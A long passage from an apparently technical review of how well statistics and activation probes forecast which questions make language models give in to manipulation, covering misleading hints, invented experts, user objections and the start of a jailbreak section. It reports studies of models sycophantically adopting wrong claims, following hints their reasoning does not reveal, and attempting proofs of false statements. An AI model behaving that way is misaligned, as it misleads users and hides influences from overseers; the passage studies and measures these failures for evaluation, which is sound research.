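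The choice of manipulation can matter more than an average suggests, because different manipulations work on different inputs. From the arguments written by all seven models, Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the one that flipped the most models on each question. Qwen3.5-9B then flipped on 69.4% of questions, compared with 45.8% when given its own arguments. They chose the arguments by their success on the same seven models, so new models might flip less often. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same pattern for jailbreaks, where three versions of one attack together succeeded on substantially more requests than the best version alone.

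Which models are easiest to manipulate depends on the type of pressure. Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how eleven models ranked when a user stated an opposing opinion and how they ranked when the user only challenged the answer. A forecast based on the text of the input should therefore be made for a specific model and manipulation. The subject of a question and the fame of the person it asks about can give a starting estimate, but that estimate will be the same for any two questions about equally famous people in the same subject.

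### Surprisal of the input

Token probabilities over the input could make finer distinctions. They require the model to process the text, but not to write an answer. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, use several measures of this kind, including surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

Mi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model would misjudge if an expression was literal or figurative. The classifier used the average and maximum, over each sentence, of measures such as surprisal, which is 3 bits for a token with a probability of one in eight. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of idioms, it predicted errors with an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for the best simple likelihood baseline. Adding measurements from the idiom itself raised the F1 to 0.50.

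Some of the highest scores mean little. For Llama 3.2 1B on one dataset, the simple baselines and the sentence-level measures all reached an F1 of 0.989, but flagging every sentence would achieve the same score if the model got about 98% of the sentences wrong.

Mi and colleagues tested only ordinary errors on unmanipulated sentences, so whether these measures predict flips is unknown. A test on factual questions would need page views as a baseline, because rare names tend to have high surprisal. Without that baseline, a classifier could appear to detect susceptibility when it was only detecting that the question was about somebody obscure.

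## Why a significant group difference can make a poor classifier

Many features differ on average between the questions on which a model flips and those on which it doesn't, such as the length of first answers in the study by Nikeghbal and colleagues. A statistically significant difference is good evidence that a feature is related to susceptibility, but a tester who uses that feature to pick out susceptible questions may still do barely better than guessing.

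### Two averages and two distributions

Suppose a tester has 1,000 susceptible questions averaging 52 words and 1,000 resistant ones averaging 50. Lengths within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 words. The effect size d, which is the difference between the means divided by that standard deviation, is 0.2.

The usual significance test for two means divides their difference by its standard error. With n inputs in each group, the result is

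t = d × √(n/2)

or 0.2 × √500 = 4.47 in this example. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same true average. Here it is below 0.00001.

To see how well length works as a classifier, take one random susceptible question and one random resistant one. The difference between their lengths has a mean of 2 words and a standard deviation of √2 × 10 = 14.1 words, because both lengths vary. The susceptible question is therefore the longer of the two with probability Φ(2/14.1) = 0.556. That probability is the AUROC, and in general

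AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

The tester can be practically certain that susceptible questions are longer on average, yet ranking a pair by length is correct only 55.6% of the time.

The number of inputs appears in the formula for t but not in the one for AUROC. More data make the two averages more precise without moving the distributions apart. With 100,000 questions per group, a difference of a fifth of a word would also give a t of 4.47, but an AUROC of 0.506.

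| Effect size d | AUROC | Best possible accuracy with equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1.09 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 82% |

By a common convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. An AUROC of 0.90 requires a d more than twice the size of a large effect. This conversion between d and AUROC assumes that d compares two normally distributed groups with equal spread. Temkit's effect sizes compare an average shift with zero, so they can't be converted this way.

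Chernoff, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the theoretical error rate for prediction*, describe the same distinction for disease. A researcher testing for significance uses a whole sample to judge whether healthy and diseased people have the same distribution of some variable. A doctor making a prediction has one patient's value and must judge which of the two distributions it came from. If both groups are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

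½ Σₓ min(f_d(x), f_h(x))

where f_d(x) and f_h(x) are the shares of diseased and healthy people with the value x. The sum is the overlap between the distributions. In the example of question length the overlap is 92%, so the best possible rule, which flags every question longer than 51 words, is wrong 46% of the time.

### When one input in ten is susceptible

Assuming equal group sizes often overstates how many flagged inputs are susceptible, because many manipulations fail on most inputs. Suppose a feature has d = 0.5 and 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are susceptible. A threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the resistant average flags 10% of the resistant inputs, or 900. That threshold is 0.78 standard deviations above the susceptible average, so it flags 22% of the susceptible inputs, or 217. Only 217 of the 1,117 flagged inputs, or 19%, are susceptible.

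A stricter threshold doesn't help much. If the tester flags only 1% of the resistant inputs, 27% of the flags are correct, but the tester catches just 3% of the susceptible inputs. Even with a feature that has d = 1.81 and an AUROC of 0.90, only 44% of the flags at the first threshold would be correct, though the tester would catch 70% of the susceptible inputs.

The same arithmetic applies to real predictors with very high AUROCs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested how models respond when someone rewrites a question without changing the task, for example by adding a red herring. When Qwen3-32B had answered the original question correctly, 8.1% of rewrites were harmful, meaning they led to a wrong answer. A score built from the model's clean margin and how far the rewrite moved its activations predicted these failures with an AUROC of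 0.953 on held-out questions and held-out kinds of rewrite. If the scores for harmful and harmless rewrites were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless rewrites would catch 86% of the harmful ones, and 43% of the flagged rewrites would be harmful.

### Small p-values from weak evidence

The p-values discussed so far were correct, and the only question was what they meant. In practice, several habits make p-values too small or make a feature's effect look larger than it is.

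Counting repeated measurements as independent inflates t. Suppose the 1,000 rows per group in the question-length example came from 50 questions, each run 20 times. A question has the same length on every run, so each group has only 50 independent lengths. The correct t is 0.2 × √25 = 1.0, far from significant. Hu and colleagues had 2,394 rewrites of 399 questions for Qwen. They resampled whole questions to estimate their uncertainty because rewrites of the same question are not independent samples. The same caution applies to Temkit's comparisons, many of which share a model and an item.

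Testing many features produces significant results by chance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, or 131,072 per token. If none were related to susceptibility, about 6,550 would still differ between the groups at p < 0.05, and one or two would at p < 0.00001. In *The Paradox of Big Data*, Smith uses simulations to argue that having many variables makes data mining both more tempting and more dangerous, because coincidental patterns become inevitable. With 100 inputs per group, the largest difference among 131,072 independent noise features would have an apparent d of about 0.6. Real activations are correlated, which lowers that figure somewhat.

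*Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* also warns that features that pass a significance test tend to look stronger than they are. If a feature has a true d of 0.2 and a tester has 50 inputs per group, the difference reaches p < 0.05 only when the observed d is about 0.4 or more. A tester who reports the feature only when it is significant will therefore overstate its effect by a factor of about two or more.

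Fitting weights to many features at once also makes the groups look more separable than they are. If 100 features of pure noise were measured on 500 susceptible and 500 resistant inputs, a linear classifier fitted to them would separate those same inputs with an apparent d of about 0.67, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.68. On new inputs, its AUROC would be 0.5. This effect grows with the number of features, and many probes have thousands.

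### Odds ratios

An odds ratio can make a weak feature seem strong even when the statistics are correct. Suppose that 25% of susceptible questions and 10% of resistant ones contain a negation. The odds of being susceptible are then three times as high for a question with a negation as for one without. But three quarters of the susceptible questions contain no negation, and negation alone predicts susceptibility with an AUROC of only 0.575. If one question in ten is susceptible, 22% of questions with a negation are susceptible, compared with 8% of those without.

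The odds ratio for a continuous feature can only be interpreted if we know what size of increase it refers to. If two groups are normally distributed with equal spread and their means differ by d standard deviations, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of belonging to the higher-scoring group by e to the power d. A feature with d = 0.5 has an odds ratio of 1.65 per standard deviation, and an odds ratio of 3 per standard deviation corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78.

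Hu and colleagues report odds ratios of 2.54 and 5.46 for failures after a rewrite, with p-values of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶. The corresponding concordances, which like AUROC measure the share of pairs ranked correctly, were 0.68 and 0.78. In Jeripity Venkata's study, fame also had a steep odds ratio but a modest AUROC.

### Evidence from medicine

Geneticists ran into this problem in genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease at up to a million points in their DNA. These studies found many significant variants, but the variants predicted who would fall ill less well than hoped. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (Lo et al., 2015) argues that this was to be expected, because significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the distributions.

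They supported the argument with a simulation of six genetic variants. They set the probability of disease for each combination of variants themselves, so they knew the best accuracy any predictor could reach. According to Chernoff and colleagues, neither the p-values nor the accuracy on the training sample tracked this best accuracy unless the sample was very large.

Accuracy on the training sample is misleadingly high when few people share each combination of variants. Many combinations may occur in only one person, and each of those predicts that person perfectly. Chernoff and colleagues calculated that if one group is expected to have about 0.6 members with a given combination, and the other group 20% fewer, the error measured on the training data is 58% below the combination's true error. With 40 expected members, there is practically no underestimate. A tester who sorts questions by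 subject, length and fame together can easily create combinations as rare as the first.

The same researchers prefer a statistic they call I:

I = (1/2n) Σₓ (n_dx − n_hx)²

where n_dx and n_hx are the numbers of diseased and healthy people with the combination x, and n is the number of people in each group. Because of the squaring, a surplus of eight people in one cell adds 64 to the sum, while eight cells with a single person each add only 8. In the simulation, I tracked the known accuracy with samples of moderate size. On a breast cancer dataset with 4,918 gene measurements from 97 patients, a method that uses I to find small groups of interacting genes cut the error rate from about 30% to 8%.

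Lo and colleagues also make the converse point, that a variable can predict well without being significant. Interactions are the clearest case. For example, two features might each be present in half of all questions, independently of each other, with a flip rate of 30% when exactly one is present and 10% otherwise. The flip rate is then 20% whether or not a given feature is present, so a significance test on either feature alone would normally find nothing. Used together, the two features give an AUROC of 0.66. A good predictor can also miss significance because the sample is small. With ten inputs per group, an observed d of 0.8 has a p-value of about 0.09, although it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71.

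In *Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine* (2020), Bzdok and colleagues found that statistical significance with poor prediction is uncommon, at least for linear models. They simulated 113,400 combinations of sample size, noise, correlation and other conditions, each with 40 candidate variables. For every dataset, they compared the smallest p-value among the variables with the share of variance the model explained in new data. Models with some predictive power nearly always contained a significant variable, but in datasets with a significant variable, models explained anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variance.

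The comparison somewhat favours that conclusion, because significant results were easy to get. Among 40 independent variables with no effect, at least one will reach p < 0.05 in 87% of datasets. Linear models also can't represent an interaction like the one in the example above unless someone adds it as a separate term, so these simulations don't contradict Lo and colleagues. One finding is consistent with theirs. When Bzdok and colleagues made the variables highly correlated, the p-values got worse by more than the predictions did. If two variables carry nearly the same information, neither adds much to the other, and both can miss significance in a model that predicts well. Activations in neighbouring layers are likely to behave like this.

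Some significant variables add little to a prediction. In one of their real datasets, which measured lung capacity in 654 people, age, sex, height and smoking were all significant. Height alone explained 74% of the variance in new data, and all four variables together explained 76%.

*Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) analyzes data on 812 very sick babies admitted to a hospital, 207 of whom died. Six of the eleven measurements taken on admission were significant predictors of death, five of them strongly so. The model that combined all eleven was wrong for 18% of the babies, compared with 25.5% for a rule that always predicted survival.

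### Attention to the expert's claim

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effect sizes in this field. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user or an authority who is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues added an invented expert to 285 MMLU questions. In one prompt, Dr. Rafael Okoye of the University of Cape Town states that the answer to a question about field extensions is A, when it is B. Each question appeared three times, once with each wrong option as the expert's claim, giving 855 prompts. They tested five 8-billion-parameter models on six layouts of the prompt, some with two experts.

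They then estimated how much each token contributed to the model's answer, using a method called integrated gradients. It replaces the input with a neutral baseline, moves back to the real input in small steps, and adds up how strongly the answer's score responds to each token along the way. The Authority Share Index is the share of the positive contributions that comes from text about the expert:

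index = authority / (authority + question)

If the expert's text contributes 6 and the question 4, the index is 0.6. The index was higher for sycophantic answers than for correct ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and layout, and the difference was significant in 24. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30, so the difference is real.

| Model | Layouts with a significant difference | Largest d | AUROC implied by that d |
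|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B Instruct | 6 of 6 | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 6 of 6 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 of 6 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

For three models, the group difference was significant in every test, but the AUROCs implied by their best layouts range from 0.69 to 0.89. Each model's d is the largest of six, so a typical layout would do worse. The conversion from d to AUROC is approximate because the two groups often had unequal variances. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a classifier on held-out questions, so Qwen's AUROC of 0.78 is estimated from its d of 1.09 rather than measured.

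The 855 prompts are not independent, since each question appears in three of them. At worst this inflates t by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. An effect of 1.09 would remain clearly significant after that correction, but some of the weaker results for the Llama 3.1 models might not. The choice of formula may also have contributed to the significant results. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of the index that includes negative contributions, and it gave significant differences in 31 of 75 configurations, compared with 57 for the version they kept. The rejected version can also divide by nearly zero, which is a good reason to reject it. But a measure chosen partly for its significant results will tend to look better on the data used to choose it.

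The timing of the measurement is a much bigger problem for forecasting. Computing the index requires both the manipulated prompt and the model's answer to it, because the method explains the score of whichever option the model chose. A tester who has the index can therefore already see from the answer whether the manipulation worked.

This dependence on the answer probably accounts for part of the effect. When the model follows Dr. Okoye and answers A, the method identifies the tokens that raised the score of A, the option the expert named. When the model answers B, the method identifies the tokens that raised the score of B, which the expert never mentioned. We would expect the expert's text to have a larger share in the first case even if the model had attended to it similarly in both. *Everything Is Prediction* describes the general problem, in which a variable predicts an outcome well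 because it is a consequence of that outcome. A fairer comparison would apply the method to the score of the expert's option in both groups.

Another weakness is that Nguyen and colleagues label an answer sycophantic if it matches the expert's wrong claim, without comparing it to the model's answer on the clean question. A model that ignored the expert and guessed would match the claim 25% of the time. Llama 3.0 8B matched it 34% of the time in one layout, so many of those answers may be ordinary mistakes. These problems don't undermine the index as a diagnosis of what influenced an answer, which is its main purpose, but it is very weak evidence that someone could have identified the susceptible questions beforehand.

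### What a weak score is good for

A score that is too weak to classify individual inputs can still save a tester a lot of work. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs are susceptible. If the tester can attack only 2,000 inputs, a random selection would include about 200 susceptible ones, and the 2,000 with the highest scores would include more.

| Effect size d | Susceptible inputs found in the top fifth | Gain over a random choice |
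|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 254 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 344 | 1.7 times |
| 1.09 | 541 | 2.7 times |
| 1.81 | 764 | 3.8 times |

With d = 0.5, a tester would need to attack 3,440 randomly chosen inputs to find as many manipulable ones as the 2,000 highest-scoring inputs contain. At the 2,000 runs per question that Guo and colleagues used, the score would save about 2.9 million runs. An AUROC of 0.64 is therefore useful when each test takes many runs and a wrong guess wastes only one test. The same score would work poorly as a filter for a deployed system, where every false alarm blocks a legitimate request.

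A tester who needs to find every susceptible input gains much less. At d = 0.5, the lowest-scoring fifth still contains about 97 of the 1,000 susceptible inputs. Testing only the top fifth also overstates the overall rate, because 17% of those inputs are susceptible, compared with 10% of all inputs. The tester could estimate the overall rate from a separate random sample.

Weak scores are also useful for estimating rates in groups. In the same example, a tester could expect about 172 flips among 1,000 new questions with scores like those in the top fifth, give or take 12, and about 48 among 1,000 like those in the bottom fifth. Any single question from either group would still be much more likely not to flip. These estimates hold only if the new questions resemble the old ones. In the data of Nikeghbal and colleagues, for example, a question's subject ranks individual questions only modestly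 well, but flip rates differ widely between subjects.

Several weak scores can combine into a strong one if they carry different information. If k features each have an effect size of d and are independent within each group, their best combination has an effect size of d√k. Twenty-five such features with d = 0.2 would have a combined effect size of 1.0, for an AUROC of 0.76. If every pair of features instead had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the combined effect size would be only 0.28, for an AUROC of 0.58.

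Many weak predictors can together make an accurate classifier. Efron gives an example using measurements of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. The boosting algorithm combined hundreds of rules, each of which split the men on a single gene and was barely better than chance. The combination misclassified 2 of the 51 men held out from fitting. A significance test on each gene would have been a poor guide to how well the genes could predict cancer together. A probe on a model's activations relies on the same possibility, since it adds up thousands of numbers that may each barely help predict whether an answer will flip.

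## Internal activations and misleading hints

After a model reads a hinted prompt, its activations carry information about both the question and the hint. Before the model writes anything, probes on those activations can predict whether its answer will change. It is much less clear which information the probes use. If they rely mostly on information about the question, a tester could make the same prediction without writing a hint.

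### From paired runs to a prediction

*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, a 2026 write-up, describes a simple probe of this kind. Its author calls it "extremely rushed" and warns that Claude, the AI model that helped produce it, tends to misinterpret or overstate results. The experiment reuses Young's data on two reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It answered each once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards a wrong option.

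A hinted prompt has the label 1 if the model switched from its answer on the clean prompt to the hinted option, and 0 if it did not.

The author then ran the model again on each hinted prompt, followed by the reasoning and answer it had given, and saved the activations at the last token of each part. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the last token of the prompt is the first whose activations can reflect the whole question and the hint. They cannot reflect the reasoning, which comes later.

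OLMo 32B has 64 layers with 5,120 activations each, and the author fitted a separate logistic regression to each layer. The author used about 80% of the questions for fitting and the rest for testing, and kept all six hinted versions of a question in the same set. With 5,120 weights and only about 900 training prompts, a linear probe can usually memorise its training data, although the author argues that it is too simple to do so.

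Mirtaheri and Belkin tested up to 16 layers per model, found that AUROC rose with depth, and reported results from the last layer. They also used a nonlinear probe, which usually did better than a linear one on activations from before the reasoning began. For two of their three hint types, they dropped every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". That filter can't be applied until the model has reasoned, so in practice a probe used before then would also be run on the prompts they excluded, and its performance on those is unknown.

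### The strength of each hint

For OLMo 32B on GPQA, hints changed 48.9% of the answers. The probe predicted which answers changed with an AUROC of 0.849 at the end of the prompt, 0.945 at the end of the reasoning and 0.950 at the end of the answer.

The two higher scores have little practical use as forecasts, because once the model has answered, anyone can check whether the answer matches the hint. This check catches every flip to the hinted option, and its only false positives are cases where the model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin used their probe for the harder task of distinguishing those cases from flips after the model had finished reasoning.

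The score of 0.849 at the end of the prompt is less certain than it looks. A second analysis in the write-up, which uses layer 36 for every probe, gives 0.749. The higher score is presumably the best result from any of the 64 layers, and picking a layer by its score on the test questions makes the score somewhat too high. The test set also contains only 264 prompts, made from 44 questions, so the standard error is at least 0.02.

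A bigger problem with comparing either score to 0.5 is that the probe could be detecting which of the six hints a prompt has. The author points out that it can't simply be detecting the presence of a hint, since every prompt has one. But the hints differ greatly in strength, so identifying the hint could be enough to raise a score above 0.5.

| Hint | Answers changed, OLMo 32B on GPQA |
|---|---|
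| Answer key obtained through unauthorised access | 81.8% |
| Answer the automated grader expects | 63.6% |
| Stanford professor's opinion | 54.5% |
| Answer key in metadata tags | 52.3% |
| Model's own supposed earlier choice | 29.6% |
| Options reordered to put the target first | 11.4% |

From these rates, ranking prompts by hint type alone would give an AUROC of 0.75. Young's ranking of the same hints over twelve models is nearly identical and would give 0.74. At layer 36, the probe did no better than this simple ranking. At its best layer, its AUROC was about 0.10 higher, which is the evidence that it can tell one question from another.

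The scores after the reasoning show a similar effect. Probes trained and tested on one hint at a time averaged 0.845, compared with about 0.94 for a probe covering all six hints. Part of that gap may be because each single-hint probe had only a sixth as much training data. The write-up gives no per-hint scores for probes at the end of the prompt, where they would matter most.

### Transfer between positions and between hints

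At layer 36, a probe fitted at the end of the prompt scored 0.563 when applied at the end of the reasoning. A probe fitted at the end of the reasoning scored 0.938 there but 0.557 at the end of the prompt. The author concludes that the model forms a new representation of the hint's influence while it reasons. The probes could also transfer poorly because they rely on different information. Before the reasoning, a probe can only use things that make a flip likely, such as a strong hint or a hard question. Afterwards, it can detect whether the flip has happened.

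The hint is also easier to recover from a model's activations at some points in the reasoning than at others. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify which option a hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, accuracy at one layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end.

Probes transferred unevenly between hint types. Using activations taken after the reasoning, probes fitted on one hint and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.745. Most pairs among the professor, earlier-choice, metadata and grader hints scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Probes fitted on the reordered options scored only 0.28 to 0.65 on other hints, and probes fitted on other hints scored 0.48 to 0.68 on the unauthorised answer key.

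The author suggests that the four similar hints share a feature for persuasion by authority, which the other two don't use, but the samples are too small to establish this. The model kept its answer on only 8 of the 44 test prompts with the unauthorised answer key, so an AUROC of 0.6 on this test set has a standard error of about 0.11. Reordering the options changed so few answers that the probe probably had fewer than 20 positive examples to learn from. Good transfer also doesn't prove that a probe has found a general feature of persuasion. The same 44 questions appear in every test set, so a probe that had only learned which questions are hard would transfer too.

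### Hard questions

The author's objection to the prompt-end result is that hard questions may be easier to flip and may also produce different activations. A probe could then predict flips by detecting hard questions, without using information about how the model responds to the hint.

Question difficulty affects the labels in two ways. When a model is unsure of its answer, even a weak effect from the hint can change it. The model is also more likely to change its answer by chance between the two runs. For example, if a model guesses among four options and the hint has no effect, its answer without the hint differs from the hinted option 75% of the time, and its second answer matches the hinted option 25% of the time. About 19% of such prompts would therefore still get the label 1, compared with none when the model is certain of its answer.

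*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how far a suggestion moves the log-odds of the suggested option, as well as whether the top answer changes. A probe fitted to that shift would depend less on the size of the model's original lead than one fitted to changes in the top answer.

Good evidence shows that difficulty matters for at least one kind of manipulation. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models go along with false mathematical statements and try to prove them. Most models did so more often on problems whose true version they could not solve, and the increase typically exceeded 20%. Difficulty hardly affected GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.

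### The missing control

To test directly where the signal comes from, the author proposes training a probe to predict the same labels from the activations at the end of the clean question, before any hint is added. If this probe does about as well as the original, the signal is difficulty or some other property of the question. If it performs at chance, the signal comes from the hint.

The write-up lists this experiment as planned, and nobody seems to have published it for misleading hints. Young's data already contain the labels, so the experiment would need only one pass over each of the 498 clean questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin also ran their models on every question without a hint and could save the activations from those runs.

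The comparison should be made separately for each hint. A probe on the clean question gives the same score to all six hinted versions, so on the pooled data it would do worse than the original probe simply because its input doesn't include which hint will be added. Its input also doesn't include which option the hint will name, and a model may be much closer to choosing C than A. A fair comparison could give the probe the named option as an extra input.

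If the clean probe succeeds, testers can use it to forecast which questions are easily flipped, whatever information it relies on. The confound still undermines the claim that the model represents its own susceptibility to a hint.

Difficulty alone will probably not identify every susceptible question. In the eleven models that Huang and Zhang tested, the effect of a user's objection was several times larger on questions near the model's decision boundary. But questions the model was certain about still made up about half of the most affected totals.

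### Predicting correctness from the question alone

Although nobody has run the control for hints, several studies show how much a probe can learn about difficulty from a clean question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict whether six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer open-ended questions correctly. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each question and averaged them separately over questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

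w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A question scores highly if its activations lie towards the correct side. The researchers fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and compared it with a classifier that saw only a numerical encoding of the question's text, produced by a different model.

| Test questions | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the text classifier |
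|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country is this city in? | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

(Each range covers the six models.)

On trivia, a probe trained without hints predicts errors about as well as the OLMo probe predicts flips, and 160 examples were enough to find a fairly good direction. The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, so a question's wording reveals much of its difficulty. The probe did better than the classifier when the subject changed.

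The failure on GSM8K is a failure to transfer from trivia to arithmetic. Activations can still carry information about which maths problems are hard, since the probe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained and tested on maths, predicted correctness well.

In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a similar probe with measures of the model's uncertainty. The probe's AUROC for predicting correctness was 6 to 11 points higher than self-consistency's and 13 to 31 points higher than token entropy's. Asking the model whether its answer was true did about as well as the probe on the two larger models. If answers flip more often on harder questions, a probe on the clean question might predict flips better than repeated sampling does.

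But a strong predictor of errors can still be a weak predictor of flips. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, and a hint flips 30% of the answers it would have got right and 60% of those it would have got wrong. Knowing exactly which answers would be wrong without the hint would predict flips with an AUROC of only 0.65. A graded measure of difficulty might do better, because a model can prefer the correct answer by only a narrow margin. The correctness scores make difficulty a plausible explanation for the OLMo result, but they can't show how much of the result it explains.

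Any new hint probe should also outperform a classifier that uses only the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe for mistakes in reasoning had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.73 after controls. A classifier using text features reached 0.78.

### Changes of mind over several turns

A study of repeated challenges comes closest to the missing control. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 4B maths questions and then sent the same follow-up message up to nine times. They recorded the activations at the last token of each turn and trained a probe to predict whether the model would change its answer on the next turn. The probe therefore uses activations recorded before the challenge whose effect it predicts, although after the first turn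 the conversation already contains earlier challenges.

When the follow-up was "Think again", the score rose from 0.50 at the lowest layer to 0.89 at layer 3 and stayed there. When it was "You are wrong", the score never exceeded 0.58 and was mostly between 0.51 and 0.55. He and colleagues balanced the data between changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would score 0.50. They describe the figures as accuracies in one place and as predicted probabilities in another, and report no error bars.

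The high score may not reflect difficulty. In the experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, early layers predicted correctness poorly and the signal levelled off around the middle of the network. A signal that is complete by layer 3 suggests something simpler, such as the identity of the question or whether the model changed its answer on the previous turn. He and colleagues don't say whether they kept all turns of a question on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the probe could have learned which questions the model repeatedly changes its answer to.

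The low score is more relevant here because "You are wrong" is much closer to a manipulation than "Think again". The result comes from one small model on one dataset, but it gives no reason to expect that activations recorded before the challenge can predict whether a model will give in.

### Agreement that builds during reasoning

Duszenko reduced the influence of difficulty by screening the questions. Each model first answered every question ten times without pressure, and Duszenko kept only those it got right more than half the time. This screening may partly explain why the probes at the end of the prompt reached a balanced accuracy of only 55–68%.

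The two scores are on different scales, which makes that result look much further below the OLMo result than it is. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.749 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 68%, and 0.849 to 77%. The OLMo probe at layer 36 therefore did about as well as the probe for the best of Duszenko's four models. The best OLMo layer's remaining advantage could come from mixing hints of different strengths and from a wider range of question difficulty. Screening doesn't remove all differences in difficulty, since a question that a model gets right six times in ten is still harder for it than one it always gets right.

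Duszenko generated 20 completions from the end of each sentence in the reasoning to find where the model commits to an answer. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the model based on Llama 8B, 87% of the sycophantic responses had an anchor, usually 5–15% of the way through the reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose fastest over the last five tokens of the anchor.

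A live monitor would not quite achieve the 73–78% that they reached there. Finding an anchor takes 20 completions for every sentence, so a monitor couldn't identify which sentence to read. For the Llama-based model, the 1,462 sycophantic anchors came from only 101 conversations, and Duszenko doesn't mention keeping sentences from one conversation together when splitting the data.

The words in the reasoning can be as informative as the activations. In a separate test on anchors, the probe scored 15 points higher than a word-count classifier for the Llama-based model but 9 points lower for Falcon-H1R-7B. Duszenko suggests that Falcon stores the relevant information in a part of its architecture that the probe didn't read.

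### Asking the model whether the hint mattered

A tester could ask the model itself instead of reading its activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Claude Opus proposed the edits for the smaller model, and the larger model proposed its own. Each did so while investigating odd responses to real users' requests. The researchers labelled each edit by running the model with and without it.

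They then tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted. Each model saw a prompt containing a hint, along with its own response agreeing with the hint, and had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. Because this judgement requires a finished response, it can't be used to warn anyone before the model responds. Each hint was either a user's opinion about a personal conflict or a cue attached to an MMLU question. The table compares the trained models with Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts.

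| Model and test | Before training: hits / false alarms | After training: hits / false alarms | Opus 4.8: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU cues | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU cues | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

(A hit is a "yes" when the hint did change the answer, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it did not.)

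Before training, the smaller model nearly always answered yes and the larger one nearly always no. Training improved both models' predictions but gave them no detectable insight into themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did.

Question difficulty also affects the results of this test. The MMLU cues pointed to a random option, which was sometimes the correct one. Answers that would have been the same without the cue were more likely to be correct, so a judge that knows the subject can do well by predicting that the cue didn't change the answer whenever the answer is correct. Karvonen and colleagues think this partly explains why Opus did well.

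Their main test is closer to a forecast, because the predictor has to judge edits to a prompt without seeing their results. Opus received a transcript from Gemma 3 27B and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.814. Access to one of three tools for interpreting Gemma's activations did not improve the predictions, with AUROCs between 0.808 and 0.812. The tools' outputs described the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Unlike the hint probes, the tools had not been trained to predict changes in behaviour. The test was easier than most practical forecasts, because it excluded edits that changed the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 50 percentage points.

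## Internal activations and jailbreaks

Researchers can combine one set of harmful requests with many different jailbreaks to test whether a probe works on a kind of manipulation absent from its training data. However, many published jailbreak probes predict something other than whether the attack will succeed.

### Harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and successful jailbreaks

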